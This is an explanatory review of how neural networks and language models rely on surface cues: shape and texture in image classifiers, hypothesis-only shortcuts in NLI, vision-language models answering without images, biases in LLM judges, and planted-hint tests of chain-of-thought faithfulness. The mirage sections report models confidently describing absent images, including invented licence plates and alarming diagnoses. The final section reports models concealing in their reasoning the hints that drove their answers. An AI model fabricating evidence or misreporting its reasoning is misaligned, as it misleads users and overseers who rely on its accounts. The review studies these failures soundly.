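The new figure is better controlled, but it measures something different: how well a network recognises an hourglass from its contours compared with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. A network could do equally well at both and still follow texture whenever shape and texture disagreed.

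### Cue preference and cue reliance

Even flawless conflicting pictures would measure only cue preference, meaning which of two cues a network follows when they point to different answers. Cue reliance is how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is removed. Suppose a network with 16 classes adds 5 points to a class's score if the shape matches and 6 points if the texture matches. It classifies a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture as an elephant, with 71% confidence. It follows texture on every conflicting picture, so its shape bias is 0%. But it still classifies a picture of a cat correctly with 91% confidence when the texture is removed, and with 96% confidence when the shape is removed, so removing either cue alone doesn't reduce its accuracy.

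To measure reliance on shape, texture and colour, Burgert and colleagues altered 800 ImageNet photographs, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the object's global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter weakens texture by smoothing surfaces while largely preserving edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people classified the photographs after the same brief exposure as in the original experiment, but chose from written category names and could answer "not clear".

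The table shows the percentage of their accuracy on unaltered photographs that people and networks kept when the images were altered. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the modern one trained for longer and on more heavily varied images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and the last three rows show transformers, a different type of network.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
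|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Weakening texture reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, but shuffling small image tiles, which disrupts local shape, reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training raised the share of accuracy kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%, which means much of the weakness came from the training recipe. However, EfficientNet, another convolutional network with an advanced training recipe, kept only 24%.

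The 6-by-6 shuffle was a stronger alteration than the filter. By the researchers' measurements, the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, while the filter left about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. When the researchers drew the edges from a 4-by-4 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50 scored 81%, compared with 55% after the actual shuffle. The edges alone therefore explain some but not most of the loss.

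Shuffling can also damage texture. The tiles in a 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so most patches of the size the larger BagNet uses would cross a tile boundary. A network that classified by small patches of fur could therefore lose accuracy even if it made no use of shape.

### Comparing equal amounts of damage

The accuracy a network loses depends on its decision rule and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to hold the second factor constant. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, without using a neural network. In the space that best separates the original images by category, they calculate J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the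 categories. Their measure of damage, the Semantic Degradation Index, is

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before, and 0.5 means the ratio has halved. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy after blurring, which weakens texture, than after warping, which distorts shape. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

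The matching cannot fully explain this reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced the shuffled tiles with a smooth warp, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur that removes more of the shape. At representative settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under the blur (64%) than under the warp (72%), as did three of the other four convolutional networks. The index also depends on which measurements go into it. Reliance on a cue is therefore always relative to a particular alteration, and neither study ranks shape and texture in general.

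### Colour, and tasks where texture is the evidence

The studies agree that colour matters least for everyday objects. Converting images to greyscale did the least harm of the three alterations to each of the ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost almost no accuracy without colour, while the standard ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy.

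The relative importance of shape, texture and colour differs in other tasks. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections, which included skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. The networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday objects, probably because a field and a residential area differ more in surface pattern than in outline. In such tasks, colour or texture can be part of the intended rule.

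Some ImageNet classes also have distinctive surfaces. For 88% of the 1,000 classes, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture, but it depended unusually little on local shape for zebras, guacamole and stone walls, among others. Relying on texture may be sensible for telling guacamole from other food, even though it is a poor way to tell a cat from an elephant.

### Is convolution the cause?

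*CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that convolutional networks remain biased towards texture and that more data will not change this. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, and pooling, which merges nearby outputs, discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. Kayyam also criticises the cue-conflict method for putting texture in the background and the suppression method for leaving traces of the cue it is meant to remove.

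Kayyam's test uses 28-by-28-pixel images of either a striped square or a dotted circle. During training, either shape or texture is enough to give the right answer. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue-conflict and suppression tests agreed in this case.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Texture alone also worked better than shape alone in a fully connected network and in a transformer, which suggests that convolution isn't necessary for the effect. The texture-only images were textured all over, which may have made texture easier to use. Hermann and colleagues measured a general tendency in networks to favour easily extracted cues, and this could produce the same result. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs is also a counterexample to a fixed preference.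 Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not its underlying mechanism, and that the bias returns when the data change.

*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an abstract presenting the same position, attributes much of the dispute to confusing local contours with global shape. It argues that networks that seem to favour shape usually depend on local fragments, without a stable representation of how the parts are arranged. This is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' main result, since they also found that the standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape. The two sides disagree more about whether an isolated ear or wheel should count as shape than about what these networks use.

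In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided some of the problems with the original pictures. They rendered 100 digital models of objects from 12 directions, covered each view with 100 different textures and left the background black. They made two versions of each picture, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another, and one with only a flat silhouette filled with texture.

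Across three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, the average shape bias was 56% on the flat pictures and 70% on the shaded ones. The standard ResNet-50 also favoured shape, with a bias of 56% on flat pictures and 69% on shaded ones, far above its 22% on the original cue-conflict pictures.

Even so, the networks recognised the shape in only 35% of the flat pictures and about 46% of the shaded ones. People told to name the shape scored 87% and 92%. The difference in instructions can't explain this gap, because counting the networks' texture answers as correct too would raise their score on the flat pictures to only about 62%.

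Shading also helped people and networks differently. From typical viewpoints, people scored 95% with or without it, but from unusual viewpoints it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. It raised the networks' accuracy more from typical viewpoints (12 percentage points) than from unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while the networks use it as another surface pattern. This may hold only for networks trained to classify single photographs. The conference abstract *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks trained on sequences of views matched human accuracy in tests of three-dimensional perception.

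Cutler and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of one transformer, ViT, to classify their pictures by shape. Its accuracy on the shaded pictures rose from 62% to 97.7%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so they must already have carried the information about shape, and the original final layer had given it too little weight. But the training and test pictures showed the same 100 models, so the result doesn't establish how well the network would recognise the shapes of models it hadn't seen.

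### Transformers and networks trained on captions

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through a procedure called attention. In ViT, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer. Swin limits attention to patches within the same window and merges patches into larger ones in later layers.

The transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested were more robust than the convolutional networks. At representative settings, the transformers kept on average about 84% of their accuracy under either the blur or the warp, while the convolutional networks kept about 68% under the blur and 72% under the warp. The transformers' features also remained better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of eight people who had viewed the original images. But architecture is only part of the explanation, because two modern convolutional networks,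 ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2, did about as well as the transformer ViT in Burgert and colleagues' test.

Results for Swin vary with the test. In Cutler and colleagues' study, it was the most texture-biased of the five networks and the only one to favour texture on the flat pictures. But Kim and colleagues found it more sensitive to shape than ViT, and it lost less accuracy than ViT when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the small tiles. Training data may partly explain this, since Cutler and colleagues' ViT had trained on about 300 times as many images as their Swin.

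CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with captions. Of the 12 networks Burgert and colleagues tested, it came closest to people overall, and both CLIP and people kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All of them showed a preference for shape in that test, but two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference on the original cue-conflict pictures.

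Similar figures don't prove that CLIP and people use similar rules. A network can keep its accuracy on shuffled images because it still recognises shapes, or because the arrangement of the parts hardly affects its decisions. Kayyam notes that vision transformers tolerate some shuffles that make an image meaningless to people. Training on images with parts covered or replaced may also have prepared some networks for the test. Comparing which images people and networks get wrong is a stricter check.

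These experiments tested CLIP and related models as image classifiers. Systems that write answers to questions about images also use a language model, which can affect the answer independently of the image.

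## Answering without the part of the input that holds the evidence

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. If the wording of the question gives the answer away, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image. A partial-input test checks for this by withholding the part of the input that should hold the evidence and measuring how accurate the model still is. The method became well known through tests on pairs of sentences.

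### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis as input and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers were shown a photograph's caption as the premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label.

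In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and beat the same kind of baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

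The clues came from the workers' habits. Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word appeared with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared in 108, and 88% of those were contradictions, probably because most captions describe an activity and a worker can contradict any activity by writing that the person is sleeping. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", possibly because the example in the workers' instructions changed dogs running through a field to animals outdoors. Neutral hypotheses were longer and often added an invented reason or detail.

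A good score without the premise can also come from general knowledge rather than such habits. In one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide whether the participants in an event were sentient, and a model can often do this from general knowledge about experts or campaigns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses.

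### Clues that the test misses

A low score on a partial-input test rules out only the clues that the tested model could find in the part it saw. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) illustrate this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. When the premise contains the code word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. Other premise code words pair with B, D and F differently, so neither code word reveals the label alone. A model can use the code only if it sees both sentences, and it can then get every answer right without understanding either one.

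SNLI itself also contains a clue of this kind. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With the extra word, it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one case, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". People wouldn't see a contradiction between the two, but children near cameras are often smiling in the training data.

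### From the dataset to the model

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- a model can solve much of the benchmark without the evidence;
- a particular model, trained on complete inputs, can solve it that way;
- that model does so even when the evidence is present.

A hypothesis-only classifier supports the claim about the benchmark, but it provides little evidence about a model trained on complete pairs, which may have learned a different rule.

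Gururangan and colleagues tested complete-input models separately on the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best model on SNLI scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the second group by construction, so a model that scores 72.7% there is probably using the premise as well.

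Changing the premise gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had answered correctly and edited the premise so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, she was in a green field in the original premise, and the ox was carrying her through the Sahara in the edited one. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both.

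RoBERTa, a language model trained on complete pairs, averaged 73% accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples. It got 90% right when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title: the model usually took the premise into account, but not reliably.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced the premise with one from another example. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Deleting the premise would give an ambiguous result, because a model trained on pairs has never seen an input with half of it missing.

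Models trained on MultiNLI switched in only 47% to 82% of cases, but those trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, switched in at least 97%. Both datasets contain strong partial-input clues, so the presence of such clues isn't enough to predict whether a model will depend on them. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data raised one MultiNLI model's switching rate from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its ordinary accuracy. However, a model could pass this test just by checking whether the two sentences share words, because unrelated sentences share few.

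### Descriptions of images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading vision-language models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images after removing the images. They call a response a mirage if it describes an image the model never received and expresses no doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as medical scans, licence plates and crowds. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

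Every model produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' consumer apps than through their programming interfaces, until the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reported similar rates of 57% to 75% among 14 models.

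Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely listed an attachment. "Normal" was among the model's most common answers, but it named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could return an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

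### The mirage score and chance

A model can produce mirages and still choose the right answer. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos, and defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks had the highest.

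However, the mirage score gives credit for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 40% with images and 25% without them has a mirage score of 0.63, although 25% is what random guessing would achieve. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses without them gets 0.67. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies removes this credit:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

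Both of these models then score zero. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, so the correction can be applied to real results. Chance accuracy is 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and 25% on MMMU-Pro (academic subjects).

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
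|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
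| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

All nine results without images are well above chance, so the main finding holds, but the corrected scores average only 0.47. By these counts, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images did not exceed the amount that images added on the two biomedical benchmarks, although Asadi and colleagues state that it always did for the models they tested. On each benchmark, the model with the highest accuracy with images had the lowest accuracy without them.

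Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate. Many medical questions include a written case history, which is evidence too, and a doctor could use it to narrow down the options.

Repeating the test helps to distinguish answers based on clues in the remaining input from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 visual tasks. Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four in all three. Other benchmark builders use partial-input tests to choose their questions. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models the text of questions without the images, to find and remove questions the models could answer from the text alone.

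### A text-only model against radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that read as if it had looked at a scan.

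The text-only model's high score is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options contains clues to the answers, but weak evidence about how other models reach their answers. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 examples from the benchmark, so it could learn patterns in that wording. The radiologists didn't have this advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that the model has learned more about chest X-rays than they have.

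Another experiment compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. The model either received the question with no mention that the image was missing, or was told that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. Accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, and uses clues that it does not use when guessing.

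The added instruction also asked the model for its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model was told the image was missing. Whatever the cause, a benchmark builder who looks for clues by asking models to guess may miss some.

### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher cross-entropy loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

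H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the wording of a yes/no question makes one answer 90% likely and the image determines the answer. Using the image then lowers the average loss by 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the wording leaves both answers equally likely. The image therefore reduces the training loss less when the answer is predictable from the question. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers in those cases.

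The researchers added such cases to the training data, pairing questions with blank or wrong images and teaching the models to decline. Before this training, the models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images. Afterwards they did so for 3% to 18%, mostly when the wrong image was of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But the trained models also sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. Across four training runs of one model, the refusal rate for valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

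### When the image is present

Removing an image shows what a model can do without it, but the model may still use the image when it has one. When Elazar and colleagues replaced the image in a set of visual questions, the model BLIP changed 65% of its answers. It changed 90% when they replaced the question instead. Some answers, especially to yes/no questions, should stay the same when the image changes, but the gap suggests that BLIP depended more on the question.

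Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of the three models in the table had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Luck explains part of this reduction, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. With images, the models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they must often have used the images there. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below chance. It may have repeated many of its text-only answers, which were all wrong on these questions, but the questions may also be unusually hard.

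Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behaviour in models' internal activity while an image was present. They ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, on each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't tell without the image. They also reworded each question four times and paired wordings of the same question that received different labels, which kept the image and topic constant.

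A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's internal activity. On the paired examples, where guessing gives 50%, linear probes of the models' main internal signal were 57% to 75% accurate on individual benchmarks. A classifier given only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better on every benchmark, but only slightly for Ovis on MedXpertQA (68.0% versus 66.7%).

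Probes that used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image reached 97%. This result is less impressive because the labels themselves depend on how much the response changes when the image is removed. The labels can also be wrong about whether a model ignored the image, since a model may use an X-ray properly and reach the same conclusion it would have guessed from the question alone.

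Accuracy was highest on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little text. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, and in others the question leads it to form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. Testing it would require altering the internal activity that the probes detect and checking whether the answers change.

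## Surface form in language models, and what models say about their reasons

"The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words, but people easily see that they mean different things. A language model given both full sentences may still treat them as equivalent, because that was usually the right answer for sentences with shared words in its training data. Researchers test for this by editing a text so that its form barely changes but its meaning does, or the reverse, and then checking whether the model's answer follows the form or the meaning.

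### Shared words as evidence of entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an early test of this kind for natural language inference. Hypothesis-only classifiers exploit clues in one sentence, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that models use a rule that compares the two sentences, by which a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the wrong answer when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

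The training data put little pressure on models to learn a better rule. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the contradicting examples had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second simple rule.

The test set, HANS, has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs built from 30 sentence templates. In half of the pairs, the hypothesis follows from the premise. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%.

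| How the hypothesis is made | Misleading example | Accuracy when entailed | Accuracy when not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words rearranged | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

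When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT got every example wrong. Three other models scored at most 11% in any category where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise.

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Online participants averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same rule as the models' mistakes.

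Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size, raised BERT's accuracy to roughly 100% in every category. However, the new pairs used the same templates as the test, and BERT failed on some templates when they were left out of training. For passives, the extra training had apparently replaced one surface rule with another. When the added passive sentences all entailed their hypotheses, BERT also accepted all the misleading ones, and when they were all misleading, it rejected all the valid ones.

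### Contrast sets

HANS tests for a rule its designers already suspected models of using. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general method. Experts take ordinary test examples and make small edits that usually change the right answer. In a task about pairs of photographs, for instance, a true sentence about two dogs becomes false when "dogs" is changed to "cats". The edited text keeps most of the original's style and vocabulary, so a model that relies on those will tend to give the same answer as before. The experts write the edits without consulting a model, so that the set isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses.

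Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. On four of them they also tested people, namely researchers who had not written the edits.

| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
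| Applying a text to a situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on every task, so the edits did more than make the examples harder for everyone. On Quoref, though, people's scores fell by almost 7 points, which suggests that added difficulty explains part of the model's drop there.

A second measure, contrast consistency, is how often a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. For film reviews this was 77.8%, so the model made at least one error in 22.2% of pairs. Its error rates on the original and edited reviews add up to 22.0%, almost the same figure, so it can seldom have misjudged both reviews in a pair. In roughly a fifth of the pairs, it seems to have given the same verdict before and after an edit that reversed the review's opinion.

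Low consistency is less informative when each set contains more examples. Consistency was 30.1% on the photograph task, which had about two edits per original. A model with the same accuracies but random errors would score about 27%.

Contrast sets can show that a model departs from the intended rule, but they can't confirm that it follows the rule, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Sentence structure and subject matter

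Current chat models are trained on instructions from many tasks, and the instructions for each task tend to have their own phrasing. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. In their example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

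For a controlled test, the researchers further trained OLMo-2 models, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical template. In testing, they kept the pair fixed and changed the words, the template or both. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

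| Wording | Usual template or its variant | Version from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but using a template from another subject cut accuracy on the original wording by more than half. Random words usually broke the association, so the Paris nonsense question, though striking, is not typical of this experiment's results.

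The design also made structure unusually useful. Shaib and colleagues worded every template as a neutral association between two things so that the wording wouldn't give away the subject. That left structure as the main sign, apart from the name itself, of whether the answer should be a country or something else. The models clearly learned to use structure, but the experiment doesn't show that they would follow it over the wording of a clear question.

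Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets. They counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. When synonyms replaced the original words, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% on familiar templates and 48% on others, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. These gaps are hard to interpret because a template that was merely clearer would also count as familiar and do better with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick had trained on these instructions, and they tested no reasoning models.

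### Order and length when models act as judges

Developers often use a language model to decide which of two answers is better. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they sometimes chose the same position both times, and so picked a different answer. The rate ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts.

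A judge that chose at random would contradict itself in half of all pairs, so these rates mix unreliable judgement with a preference for one position. The direction of the contradictions helps to separate the two, because random choices would favour each position about equally often. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges of overall quality chose the first position both times in 16.4% of comparisons and the second both times in 5.4%.

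The position a model prefers varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position there, by 273 to 27. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction worked out on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

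Stronger models generally show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins departs from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than 5 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A low figure doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because a preference for the first position on some questions can cancel a preference for the second on others.

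Length is harder to isolate, since a longer answer may really be better. One measure, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses, is

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. *PRIMEAPE* instead uses human ratings to hold quality roughly fixed. When people rated two answers as tied but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less.

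Longer answers also tend to contain more detail, which may be why the judges favor them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested vision-language models as judges of answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but fell to just above chance when that share was raised to 50%.

### Planting a hint

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this doesn't necessarily remove surface effects. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models responded to how methodical a source sounded but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones, with or without written reasoning. The reasoning might still reveal which cue decided the answer, and reading it would be a much easier way to find that cue than editing inputs one at a time.

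To check, experimenters plant a cue whose effect they can measure. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and calculate

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option that fit the pattern, but never mentioned the reordering in their explanations.

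Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training by reward made models use hints more, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

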